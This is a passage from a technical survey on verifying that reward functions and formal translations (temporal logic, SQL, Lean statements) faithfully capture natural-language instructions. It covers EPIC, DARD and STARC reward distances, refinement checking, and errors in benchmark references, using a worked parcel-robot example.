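EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it has to evaluate the reward on impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This is deliberate, since a step that is impossible in one building may be possible in another. The approach works badly for a reward that a neural network has learned from examples, because the examples include nothing like a teleporting robot and the network's output on such steps is arbitrary.

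Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, to avoid this. It keeps the two steps of EPIC but draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow one another, but they are close together. In a simulation of a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from numerical scores with one learned from preferences. Measured by the true reward, agents trained on the score-based reward got 82.3, and agents trained on the preference-based reward got 32.8. With samples from random movement, EPIC rated the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true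 reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly rated the score-based reward closer (0.050 against 0.064).

In exchange, DARD assumes that the environment will not change much after the comparison, as it would if boxes were left in a corridor. DARD is also less necessary for the parcel robot's reward code than for a learned reward, because a rule such as "subtract *w* on entering the wet square" gives a sensible number even if the robot teleports there.

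*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from how a reward orders all policies, including bad ones, in a given environment. It uses the result that two rewards produce the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, a potential, and *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. Suppose the robot skids into the puddle one time in ten when it makes a certain turn. A penalty of 5 for each skid and a flat penalty of 0.5 for each turn have the same expected value, so they are interchangeable as long as the risk stays at one in ten, but not if it changes, for example because someone waxes the floor.

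A STARC distance (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison) removes potentials and redistribution, divides by the size of what remains to remove scaling, and then measures the distance. One way to do the first part is to pick any fixed policy π, calculate the expected future reward V(s) from each state under it, and replace the reward by

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's real behaviour. The result is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order, so on the open map it separates 5 from 7 even though both robots take the dry route.

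Skalse and colleagues also measure regret differently, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If crossing and refusing are the only options on a blocked day, an owner who meant 5 and gets a robot with 7 loses 1 point out of a possible 1. They prove that every STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so this regret is small exactly when the distance is small. EPIC provides neither bound for this kind of regret, and it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

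These guarantees hold for exact calculations in finite environments. In a continuous simulation, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They obtained about 0.9 for a reward and a version of it with an added potential, whose true distance is 0. They obtained 1.7 for the reward and its exact opposite, and the estimates ranked all the rewards they tried correctly. The estimate is therefore useful for comparing candidates, but it would fail as a test of whether two rewards are the same. Missing data also affects older measures. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that EPIC's canonical form becomes unstable as more possible steps go unsampled.

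### A second reward is always needed

EPIC, DARD and STARC each compare two reward functions, so they can't directly check a reward against an instruction like "don't go over the wet floor". Jenner and Gleave make the same point about learned rewards. They note that EPIC can measure how far a learned reward is from the true reward, but reward learning is most useful when nobody has the true reward, and then EPIC "cannot tell us if any of these learned models are correct".

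Rocamonde and colleagues had this problem with rewards taken directly from a sentence. They gave a model that matches images to text a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and used how well a picture of the simulated robot matched the prompt as the reward. No true reward existed for kneeling, so to calculate an EPIC distance they had people label pictures as showing the goal or not, and compared the reward with the labels. The labels stood in for the sentence, so the comparison was only as good as the labelling. The distance fell smoothly as the image models got larger, but success at kneeling jumped from 0% with the three smaller models to 100% with the largest.

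When there is no true reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several candidates and looking for clusters, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. A cluster is weaker evidence when its members share a source of error. Dai and colleagues collected 30 formulas from one language model, and the most common one was wrong. A cluster of rewards from a single model could be wrong in the same way.

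Equivalence can still help a person compare a reward with a sentence. Jenner and Gleave search for a potential that makes a reward as simple as possible, for example by making most of its values zero, and then display the result. On a grid where the original reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they added confusing potentials and recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated human feedback stayed noisy, which suggests the noise was a real difference in the reward and not just a potential.

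### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Some instructions cannot be translated correctly into the usual kind of reward, a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step and not on earlier ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks such rewards can express in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), where a task might be a set of acceptable policies. Markov rewards cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because none makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all others.

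A variant of another of their examples shows why. Suppose the parcel robot must leave a room by one door and return by the other, in either order. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for leaving by the left and right doors, and b_L and b_R the rewards for returning by them. The acceptable trips earn a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L, while the unacceptable trips earn a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable trips cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

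Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The task must already be stated formally, for example as a list of acceptable policies, so the algorithm cannot start from an instruction. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments while no single reward expresses it in all of them. If a translator doesn't know which building the robot will work in, there may therefore be no reward that is correct for every possible building.

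A later paper, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), disputes how much this matters. It objects to defining a goal by the behaviour it should produce, partly because some of the failures depend on situations that the agent never reaches. It starts from preferences between histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. Four standard axioms of rational choice guarantee a reward that may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward needs a fifth, under which adding the same step to the start of two histories can weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The two-door task breaks this rule because the right door is the better way back after leaving by the left door, but the worse one after leaving by the right. A translator can repair this by storing the first door in the state, so that the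 current step includes the information the reward needs.

The four standard axioms also exclude some goals. One requires the user to either prefer one outcome in every pair or judge the two equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that writing down a reward rules out goals whose parts the user cannot compare or trade off. For example, a robot's reward sets exactly how many late parcels are as bad as one ruined motor, even if the owner has never considered the question.

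Another axiom, *continuity*, conflicts with the reading "never". If a dry delivery is better than refusing, and refusing is better than getting wet, continuity requires some mixture of dry and wet deliveries that is as good as refusing. Suppose that on the dry route the robot has a probability *q* of skidding into the puddle and then continuing to the desk. The route earns 2 − *wq* on average and refusing earns 0, so the robot sets out whenever *q* is below 2/*w*. With *w* = 7 it accepts a risk of up to 28%, and with *w* = 2,000 it accepts one in a thousand. A larger penalty lowers the risk the robot will take, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. An owner who means "never, at any risk" therefore needs a separate constraint, such as the formula G ¬wet.

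## Refinement: checking that a reward allows only what the instruction allows

"Take the parcel to the desk and don't go over the wet floor" leaves many choices open, such as which side of the corridor the robot keeps to and when it sets off. A trained robot will make these choices in one particular way, so a check that required the reward to allow exactly what the instruction allows would reject almost every reward. Two-way equivalence suits a comparison between two rewards, but a one-way relation makes more sense between an instruction and a reward. The reward may narrow the choices the instruction leaves open, but it may not allow anything the instruction rules out. Compiler writers use the same relation and call it *refinement*.

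### Choices that a C program leaves open

Suppose a C program computes f() + g(), where f prints "a" and g prints "b". C doesn't fix which function runs first, so the source program allows two outputs, "ab" and "ba". The compiler picks one, say "ab". The compiled program's set of outputs, {ab}, is a subset of the source's, {ab, ba}, so the compiled program refines the source. A test that required the two sets to be equal would reject the compiled program whichever order the compiler picked.

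C programmers call this *unspecified behaviour*. In *Proposal for C2y*, Celeste (2026) suggests removing this particular freedom, arguing that languages, hardware and compilers have advanced since C's early days. If the C committee agreed, the source would allow only one of the two outputs, and a compiler that produced the other would become faulty even though nobody had changed it.

*Undefined behaviour* gives the compiler even more freedom. A draft of the C++ standard on a University of Victoria page defines it as behaviour on which the standard "imposes no requirements". If a C program divides by zero, the compiled version may stop, print nonsense or carry on, and any of these outcomes refines the source.

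Programmers and compiler writers need to know where this freedom applies, so the C standard lists the cases in an annex. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Unspecified Behavior* reproduces the list of unspecified behaviours, and CMU SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior* gives the undefined ones, each with the clause it comes from. The list of undefined behaviours has gaps. For example, the forum post *Undefined behaviour in C23* points to programs that use an external name that neither the program nor the standard defines. The C++ draft covers gaps with a general rule that behaviour may also be undefined where the standard omits a definition, so compiler writers know how to treat omissions.

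Proofs about compiled code can also hold when the description allows more runs than the code can produce. For example, the Ethereum proofs by Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou ignore fees, so the readable description lets a contract pass any amount of gas (the fee for computation) to another contract, while the compiled code passes one specific amount.

### Why a robot that does nothing passes the simplest test

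Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) is a mathematical theory of systems that interact through events. *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes*, by Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe, sets out its model, and a program called FDR checks whether one CSP process refines another. CSP has several versions of refinement, and the differences between them matter for rewards.

A *trace* is a finite sequence of events that a process can perform. A process Q is a *trace refinement* of a specification P if

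traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P).

Let the parcel robot's events be *dry* (taking the dry route), *wet* (crossing the puddle) and *deliver*. If P allows any sequence without *wet*, a robot that crosses the puddle correctly fails the test. But CSP also has a process called STOP, which does nothing. Its only trace is the empty one, which every process has. The University of Oxford's manual for FDR notes that STOP therefore refines every process in this sense and "satisfies any safety specification". A robot with a flat battery behaves like STOP, so it passes the test. It would pass even if P were the process that takes the dry route and then delivers, because traces record what a process may do, not what it must do.

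*Failures refinement* adds the missing half. A *failure* is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process can refuse after s. The refining process may not refuse anything that the specification could not refuse at the same point:

failures(Q) ⊆ failures(P).

Suppose a specification takes the dry route and then delivers. At the start, it can refuse *wet* and *deliver*, but not *dry*. STOP refuses all three, so it fails the refinement check.

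Failures also distinguish two meanings of "or". If the instruction is "take it to reception or to my desk", the choice may belong to the robot or to the user, who will press a button when the robot arrives. The traces are the same in both cases. If the robot chooses, a robot that only ever goes to reception is a failures refinement. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) gives a small example of this form, in which the refined process settles a choice between two events. If the user chooses, the robot may not refuse either destination, so a robot that only ever goes to reception is not a failures refinement.

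The strictest of the three versions also rules out *divergence*, an endless run of internal actions with no visible event. In the previous section, a poorly chosen bonus kept the robot pacing forever. If the specification treats single steps as internal and only deliveries and contact with the puddle as visible, that pacing is a divergence.

Cocotec's *Refinement Checking* describes how FDR checks refinement by exploring pairs of states, one from the specification and one from the implementation. At each pair, FDR compares what the two processes can do and, in stricter versions of the check, what they can refuse. It then explores every pair that the next event can lead to. It visits pairs in order of distance from the start, so the first counterexample it finds is one of the shortest. If it runs out of new pairs without finding a counterexample, the refinement holds.

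### Refinement for a reward function

A process either can or cannot perform a trace, whereas a reward function only gives scores. To get a set of behaviours from a reward, a checker has to look at what a robot would do to score well.

Fix one environment and one reading of the instruction, and let B be the set of complete paths through the environment that the reading allows. Let V(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns, and V* the highest total any policy can earn. The reward *refines* the reading with margin ε if

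V(π) ≥ V* − ε  ⟹  every path that π can produce is in B.

In words, every policy that scores within ε of the best behaves as the reading allows. B contains complete paths, so standing still forever counts as a path that never reaches the desk, and a reading that requires delivery excludes it.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use a closely related one-way condition. They call a translation from one objective to another *optimality preserving* if every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the old one. The old objective may have other optimal policies that are not optimal for the new one.

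The one-way condition avoids some of the limits on what a reward can express. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries and may use a noisy corridor for at most one of them. Three of the four plans are acceptable, but as with the two doors in the previous section, no ordinary reward makes exactly those three optimal. Abel and colleagues show this with a similar case. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set only if it contains every policy that picks, in each state, from a fixed list of actions for that state. Refinement requires only that every optimal plan be acceptable. Subtracting one point for each noisy trip meets this requirement, because it makes "quiet both times" the best plan. Similarly, a reward for moving left refines "always move in the same direction".

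The drawback is that the check reports no fault when a user who allowed one noisy trip to save time gets none. A stricter standard is therefore appropriate for the earlier step, from the sentence to a formula. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, call a formula equivalent to an instruction if any plan that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Their formula for "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" requires the robot to pick up the box at some point and later put it down in the storage area. It leaves the route and the timing open, as the sentence does. If the formula fixed the route, the check would reject good rewards.

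### Why the definition has a margin

Training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy. Alur and colleagues point out that a guarantee about optimal policies is of no use if the learned policy is only close to optimal for the new objective. They call a translation *robust* if policies close enough to optimal for the new objective are always close to optimal for the old one.

The parcel robot shows the difference when *w* = 4.1. When the dry route is open, taking it earns 2 and crossing the puddle earns 1.9. The optimal policy takes the dry route, so the reward passes with a margin of zero. But a robot that has learned to score within 0.1 of the best may drive through the puddle every time.

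The policies so far have made no random choices, but many learning methods produce policies that do, and the strict definition is too demanding for these. With *w* = 5, a robot that crosses with probability *p* and otherwise takes the dry route earns 2 − *p* on average, so for a small enough *p* it is within any margin. A check can therefore only put a limit on how often the robot breaks the rule. The *gap* is the difference between the best total and the best total on a forbidden path. On a map where moves always succeed, a policy within ε of the best breaks the rule with probability at most ε divided by the gap. With *w* = 5 the gap is 1, so a margin of 0.5 still lets the robot cross on up to half its trips. To guarantee fewer crossings, the owner needs a larger gap or more accurate training.

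### Running the check on the parcel robot

A computer can do the whole check for a small map with known behaviour. Someone first writes the reading as a formula, which for the "never" reading is G ¬wet ∧ F desk. The computer then finds the policies within the margin and passes them to a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. If a policy violates the formula, the model checker returns a path that shows the violation.

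Listing the policies is impractical even here, because 20 squares and 5 actions give about 95 trillion deterministic policies. It is quicker to add a small memory to the map, with three values: "dry so far, not delivered", "dry so far, delivered" and "has been wet". The result is a *product* of the map and the formula, a standard construction in work on temporal logic, and it has only 60 combinations of square and memory. The computer finds the best total overall, then the best total among paths that end up wet or undelivered. If the two totals differ by more than ε, the reward passes. Otherwise, the best wet or undelivered path is the counterexample.

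The results for ε = 0.5 are as follows.

| Map | Penalty *w* | Totals | Within the margin | G ¬wet | F desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route open | 2 | cross 4, dry 2, refuse 0 | cross | broken | satisfied |
| Dry route open | 5 | dry 2, cross 1, refuse 0 | dry | satisfied | satisfied |
| Dry route open | 7 | dry 2, refuse 0, cross −1 | dry | satisfied | satisfied |
| Dry route blocked | 2 | cross 4, refuse 0 | cross | broken | satisfied |
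| Dry route blocked | 5 | cross 1, refuse 0 | cross | broken | satisfied |
| Dry route blocked | 7 | refuse 0, cross −1 | refuse | satisfied | broken |

On the open map, the check rejects a penalty of 2 and returns the path "start, floor, wet, floor, desk". It accepts a penalty of 5, with a gap of 1, and a penalty of 7, with a gap of 2. Raising the penalty further doesn't widen the gap, because from 6 upwards the best forbidden path is refusing, and the reward for refusing doesn't depend on the puddle penalty.

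On the blocked map, a penalty of 7 makes the robot leave the parcel undelivered. Its path satisfies the prohibition, so a checker that had translated only "don't go over the wet floor" would have accepted it, just as the trace test accepts STOP. The full formula also requires the parcel to reach the desk, so it rejects the path.

But the other penalties also fail on the blocked map, as would any reward, because nothing satisfies this formula there, so B is empty. The fault is in how the instruction was read. If the owner explains that staying dry matters more, the formula becomes G ¬wet ∧ (open → F desk), where "open" means that the dry route is open. A penalty of 7 then passes on both maps, and 5 fails on the blocked one. If the owner meant "avoid it if you can", the earlier formula (open → G ¬wet) ∧ F desk applies, and 5 passes on both maps while 7 fails on the blocked one. A failed check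 shows that the reward and the formula disagree, but someone still has to decide which of them to change.

### Large and unknown environments

A pass holds only for the map that the computer checked. If each of the 17 squares other than the start, the desk and the wet patch may or may not hold a box, there are 131,072 possible maps, which a computer can still check. Each further yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain door is open, doubles the number, so adding thirty doors brings it to about 140 trillion. A robot that steers by camera has far more possible states than this, too many to list.

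The check also requires the probability of each outcome of an action. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually has to learn these probabilities by trial, so the translated reward should ideally work whatever they are. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can do this for a goal as simple as "eventually reach the desk", even if the reward depends on the robot's entire history.

The same argument applies to a robot that can reach the desk by a ramp or a lift. If the lift is broken and never comes, the reward has to favour the ramp. If the lift always comes eventually but takes a very long time, and the ramp fails one time in a hundred, the lift is the more reliable choice. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery worth 10 points is worth about 0.0004 after 1,000 steps, so the slow lift is worth almost as little as the broken one and the robot takes the ramp. A discount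 factor closer to 1 would solve the problem for this lift, but the translator would have to know how slow the lift is to choose it, and the same problem would return with an even slower lift.

Averaging the reward per step over an endless run, instead of discounting it, removes this difficulty but creates another. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit doesn't change the average over an endless run, so under an ordinary reward a car that never visits can score as well as one that visits once. The paper solves this with a *reward machine*, a reward function with a small memory. In this example, the machine counts visits and gives a point per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that for every LTL formula there is a reward machine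 whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities. This answers a question that Alur and colleagues had left open.

Learning a good policy for such an objective can still take an unlimited amount of time. Suppose the robot has to wait indefinitely in one of two charging bays without ever getting wet, and one bay has a leak that drips with a chance of one in a million each hour. Over an endless wait, the leaky bay is certain to wet the robot, so only the other bay meets the objective. But after 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, there is a 90% chance that the leaky bay hasn't dripped. Alur and colleagues use two such environments to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for every "never" objective after a number of trials fixed in advance. The 2024 result guarantees success only in the limit. For continuous states and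 actions, such as a robot arm's angles and forces, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists guarantees for learning LTL objectives as an open problem.

A deadline makes the problem much milder. Over an eight-hour shift, the robot has about an eight in a million chance of getting wet in the leaky bay, so mistaking one bay for the other does little harm. "Never" in an instruction to a delivery robot probably means "not while you're working here", and if the translator writes that down, the objective is far easier to check.

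### Properties that nobody named

Refinement protects only what the specification mentions, and this has caused security problems in compilers. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) describes a program that stores a secret key in a variable x, uses it, and then sets x to 0 to wipe the key from memory. The rest of the program never reads x again, so an optimising compiler deletes the last assignment. The program still gives the same output for every input, so a validator that compares inputs and outputs would accept the change. But the key now stays in memory, where an attacker may be able to read it.

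To catch this, Namjoshi and Tabajara have the checker also specify what an attacker can observe, such as the memory at the end of the run, and which property must still hold. The property often concerns pairs of runs. For example, two runs that differ only in the secret should look the same to the attacker, and testing this requires comparing the runs.

They also found that requiring a secure source program to compile to a secure target isn't enough. Suppose the source program stops when the key is invalid. An observer can then tell whether the key was valid, so the source already leaks a little. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to it, and the compiler could expose the whole key without breaking the rule. To prevent this, they require every violation in the target to match a violation of the same type in the source, with the same inputs.

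The parcel robot's blocked corridor needs similar care. No route there satisfies the "never" reading, so a rule that excused the reward whenever the reading was impossible to meet would excuse crossing the wet floor as well as refusing to cross it. If the checker matches violations by type, the boxes excuse only a missing delivery, as expressed by G ¬wet ∧ (open → F desk).

The formula also doesn't restrict where else the robot goes. If the shortest dry route runs through a meeting room, a robot trained with a penalty of 7 will interrupt the meeting, and the reward will still pass the check. The check treats anything the formula doesn't mention as a free choice, much as the C++ draft can leave behaviour undefined by not mentioning it. Programmers can look up that rule, but people who send a robot down a corridor follow no such rule and don't list the choices they meant to leave open.

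Some omissions are harder to repair than a missing room. Suppose the robot works in a hospital and the translator adds a bonus for delivering urgent medicine quickly. Each delivery, taken alone, is dry and successful, but anyone in the corridor can tell from the robot's speed which patients are seriously ill. No LTL formula about a single path can forbid this, because the leak appears only when two deliveries are compared. The owner would also have to think of the leak before any checker could look for it.

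## Comparing a translation with a reference answer

The refinement check needs a formula that somebody has already accepted as the right reading of the instruction. Researchers who test translators usually have something similar, a *reference translation* (often called the "gold" answer) that a person wrote by hand for each test sentence. They run the translator on hundreds or thousands of sentences and report the share of outputs that match their references. Two correct translations can look quite different, so the researchers first have to decide what counts as a match.

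Researchers have tried several answers to this in *semantic parsing*, the translation of sentences into a formal language that a computer can run or reason with. A common target is SQL, a language for asking questions of a database that stores information in tables of rows and columns.

### Matching the text or matching the results

Suppose a user asks for the weight of the heaviest dog. One SQL query computes the maximum weight, and another sorts the dogs from heaviest to lightest and returns the first weight. Both are correct, but if the first query is the reference, *exact match* rejects the second because it compares the queries as text. Running both queries on a database and comparing the results avoids this problem, but it can accept a wrong query. If the user wants the names of all the dogs, a query that returns only the names of dogs under 10 years old passes whenever every dog in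 the test database is under 10.

*ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) uses these examples to criticise the two standard measures. Across nine translation systems, it reports false positive rates of up to 23.0% and false negative rates of up to 28.9%. The paper's own measure rewrites both queries by fixed rules before comparing them. Many of the rules apply only if the database meets a certain condition. For example, the two queries about the heaviest dog are interchangeable only if the table contains at least one dog.

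What researchers would like to know is whether two queries give the same result on every possible database. No algorithm can decide this in general. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, placed the practical measures around this ideal, from strictest to loosest:

exact match ⟹ same result on every database ⟹ same result on a test suite ⟹ same result on one database.

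A query that passes one of these tests also passes every test to its right. A *test suite* here is a set of databases, and Zhong and colleagues built theirs to catch queries that are almost right. Suppose the reference query selects people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice". They changed one detail at a time to produce variants such as "over 34", "33 or over", and "Bob" instead of "Alice", with an average of 94 variants per reference. A database can distinguish "34 or over" from "over 34" only if it contains an Alice who is exactly 34. They therefore generated 1,000 random databases, inserted values from the reference query, and kept a database only if it distinguished the reference from a variant that the databases already kept had not.

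A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the variants from the reference, and the 1,000 databases together failed on less than 1%. Spider, a widely used collection of questions, has an official measure that compares queries clause by clause. The researchers checked by hand 100 predicted queries on which this measure disagreed with their test suite, and the test suite was right every time. The official measure's false negative rate averaged 2.5% over 21 systems and was 8.1% for the worst affected system.

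Some of the variants that returned the same results as the reference on every database turned out to mean the same thing. Another matched because the reference was wrong. It selected cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, a condition no city can meet, so both queries always returned nothing.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Random databases can miss a difference that shows up only with a particular combination of rows. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to look for such a combination directly. Suppose one query returns every id above 1, another returns every id above 2, and the table has a single row with an unknown id *x*. The solver looks for a value of *x* that makes the results differ, and finds *x* = 2, which only the first query returns. Real queries involve more rows, as well as dates and text, but the principle is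 the same.

SpotIt starts with tables of one row and works up to five, so the databases it finds are small enough for a person to read. It then runs both queries on each database in ordinary database software, which confirmed between 93% and 96% of the differences. If the solver runs out of time or a query uses a command it can't handle, SpotIt leaves the prediction marked as passing. Its scores are therefore still upper limits on how often the predictions agree with the references.

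Klopfenstein and colleagues collected the predictions of ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, another widely used collection. BIRD's official test compares results on one database, and SpotIt examined only the predictions that passed that test. In a second version, the researchers also tested each system's predictions on the databases they had found for the other nine. The table shows the top five systems on the official test and one lower-ranked system, with their ranks among the ten.

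| System | One test database | SpotIt | SpotIt with shared databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% (1st) | 58.80% (3rd) | 57.82% (4th) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2nd) | 59.84% (1st) | 59.13% (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3rd) | 55.87% (6th) | 55.02% (6th) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4th) | 59.45% (2nd) | 59.00% (2nd) |
| CSC-7B | 69.17% (5th) | 58.54% (4th) | 57.95% (3rd) |
| CHESS | 63.62% (9th) | 52.87% (9th) | 52.35% (9th) |

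SpotIt alone lowered the ten scores by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and sharing databases brought the total fall to between 10.2 and 14.3. For CSC-32B, that amounts to 207 queries that had passed the official test but differed from the reference on some small database. The five-row limit probably left few differences undetected. When the researchers varied the limit from one row to seven for CSC-32B, raising it from one to two had a large effect, but raising it beyond three had little further effect.

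The solver found these databases in under four seconds on average, which is fast enough for routine use. But on Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, it could handle only 60.9% of the query pairs from one system and 50.9% from another.

### When the reference is wrong

Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 of CSC-32B's disagreements with the reference. The prediction was wrong in only 26% of them, and the question was ambiguous in another 10%. Most of the rest came from faulty references, so such disagreements don't necessarily mean that the ten systems are worse than their official scores suggest.

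One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The test results "-" and "+-" both count as normal, so the reference query should have excluded both. Its condition was "not equal to '-' or '+-'", which makes sense in English, but the database software treats "+-" as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only "-". A single patient with the result "+-" can make its answer differ from the correct query's. Both queries happened to return the same date of birth on BIRD's own database, so the official test missed the difference.

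All ten systems disagreed with the reference on that question. They did so on 36 questions in total. The reference was faulty on 31 of these, three were ambiguous, and the systems were wrong on only two. Agreement between systems was much better evidence here than in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, where the most common of 30 formulas was wrong. One model produced all of those formulas, whereas the ten systems were built in different ways, though some are closely related.

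An ambiguous case concerned male patients whom a hospital tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behcet disease. The question was how many of them did not stay in hospital for treatment. The reference joins the table of patients to the table of examinations and counts the rows, so it counts a patient with two matching examinations twice. CSC-32B's predicted query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database, but on a database with only one such patient, who has two examinations, the reference returns 2 and the prediction returns 1. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings, since someone studying the hospital's workload might want the number of examinations. The wording "how many male patients" seems to favour the prediction, but the prediction gets no point under the stricter measure.

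Faulty references are common enough to change which system looks best. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent flag suspicious entries and human experts judge them. They found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a 498-question subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that have public references. Their count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. One reference swapped latitude and longitude. Another used a column that includes kindergarten for a question about grades 1 to 12.

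They then corrected 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 systems on both versions. Some systems' rankings changed by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. In SpotIt's table, the stricter comparison had lowered CHESS's score by about 11 points. A stricter comparison can penalize a correct translation when the reference is wrong, so checking the references may help more than improving the comparison.

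### Formulas that refer to the wrong thing

Systems that translate sentences into temporal logic often get very high scores on existing tests. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these scores cover only part of the task. A typical system first *lifts* the sentence by replacing each concrete phrase with a placeholder, so that "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2". It then translates the lifted sentence into a formula. Finally, it must *ground* the placeholders by linking each one to something the robot can detect. Many evaluations score the formula before this last step.

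For the parcel instruction, the lifted formula is G ¬prop1 ∧ F prop2. A translator could get this formula right and receive a perfect score, but still link prop2 to the reception desk instead of the user's desk. The parcel would then go to the wrong place.

English and colleagues built three sets of sentences, one each for a warehouse, a search-and-rescue operation and a city with traffic lights. The sentences refer to objects in varied ways, such as "long chair" for a bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for a wine glass. The best system, NL2TL, translated every sentence correctly when given correctly lifted sentences. When the researchers combined it with the best available components for lifting and grounding, the share of correct formulas fell to 54.4% for search and rescue, 60.1% for traffic lights and 46.2% for the warehouse.

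Each sentence also comes with two short sequences of events, one that a correct formula accepts and one that it rejects. The share of formulas that classified both sequences correctly was 54.4%, 60.8% and 46.2%, almost the same as the share that matched the reference. Two examples per sentence were nearly as informative as a full reference formula, but this may not hold for other kinds of error. A formula that refers to the wrong object will fail on almost any example, while one with a subtle timing mistake might pass both.

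### Theorems that each imply the other

Mathematicians use the proof assistant Lean to write theorems in a formal language and check their proofs. Lean can't check whether a formal theorem matches the one in the textbook, so researchers compare it with a reference statement. The natural test is to prove that each statement implies the other.

*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test accepts far too many pairs of statements as equivalent. Lean users can now prove both 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove Fermat's Last Theorem directly. The converse can be proved the same way, so the two count as equivalent. Better provers make this problem worse, because they can prove more theorems outright.

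Database queries mostly avoid this difficulty because their results depend on the database, and two unrelated queries will usually return different results on some database. A theorem has no such variation because it is always true. A robot's formula can become trivial in the same way on a fixed map. If a building has no wet floors, every route satisfies G ¬wet, so on that map the formula is equivalent to one that imposes no requirement.

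A measure called BEq is meant to avoid the trick. It assumes one statement, searches for a proof of the other with a restricted set of commands, and checks that the proof mentions the assumed statement. These restrictions make BEq strict. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that on translations of undergraduate exercises from the ProofNet collection, BEq accepted no wrong translations but recognised only 8 of 49 correct ones. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) developed BEq+, which replaces BEq's language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. BEq+ recognised 48.3% of the correct translations in a larger set of 3,752 pairs.

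However, a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ on pairs of unrelated statements that are logically equivalent only because both are provable, and it accepted 94% to 96% of them.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) instead specifies in advance which steps may turn one statement into the other. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or an "if and only if" from Lean's library, change the variables, or weaken the statement, for example by dropping one of two claims. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. The program that searches for these chains also runs several checks on them. For example, it rejects a proof that still works without the assumed statement.

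On 100 non-equivalent pairs, half of them written to exploit weaknesses like these, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq none. On the test part of the larger collection, SemantEq accepted no wrong translation and recognised 65.6% of the correct ones, against 61.8% for BEq+. These two shares need some caution because Li and colleagues had first changed 102 of the human labels, all from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", and had checked 88 of those pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. With the original labels, SemantEq recognised 51.4% and BEq+ 48.8%.

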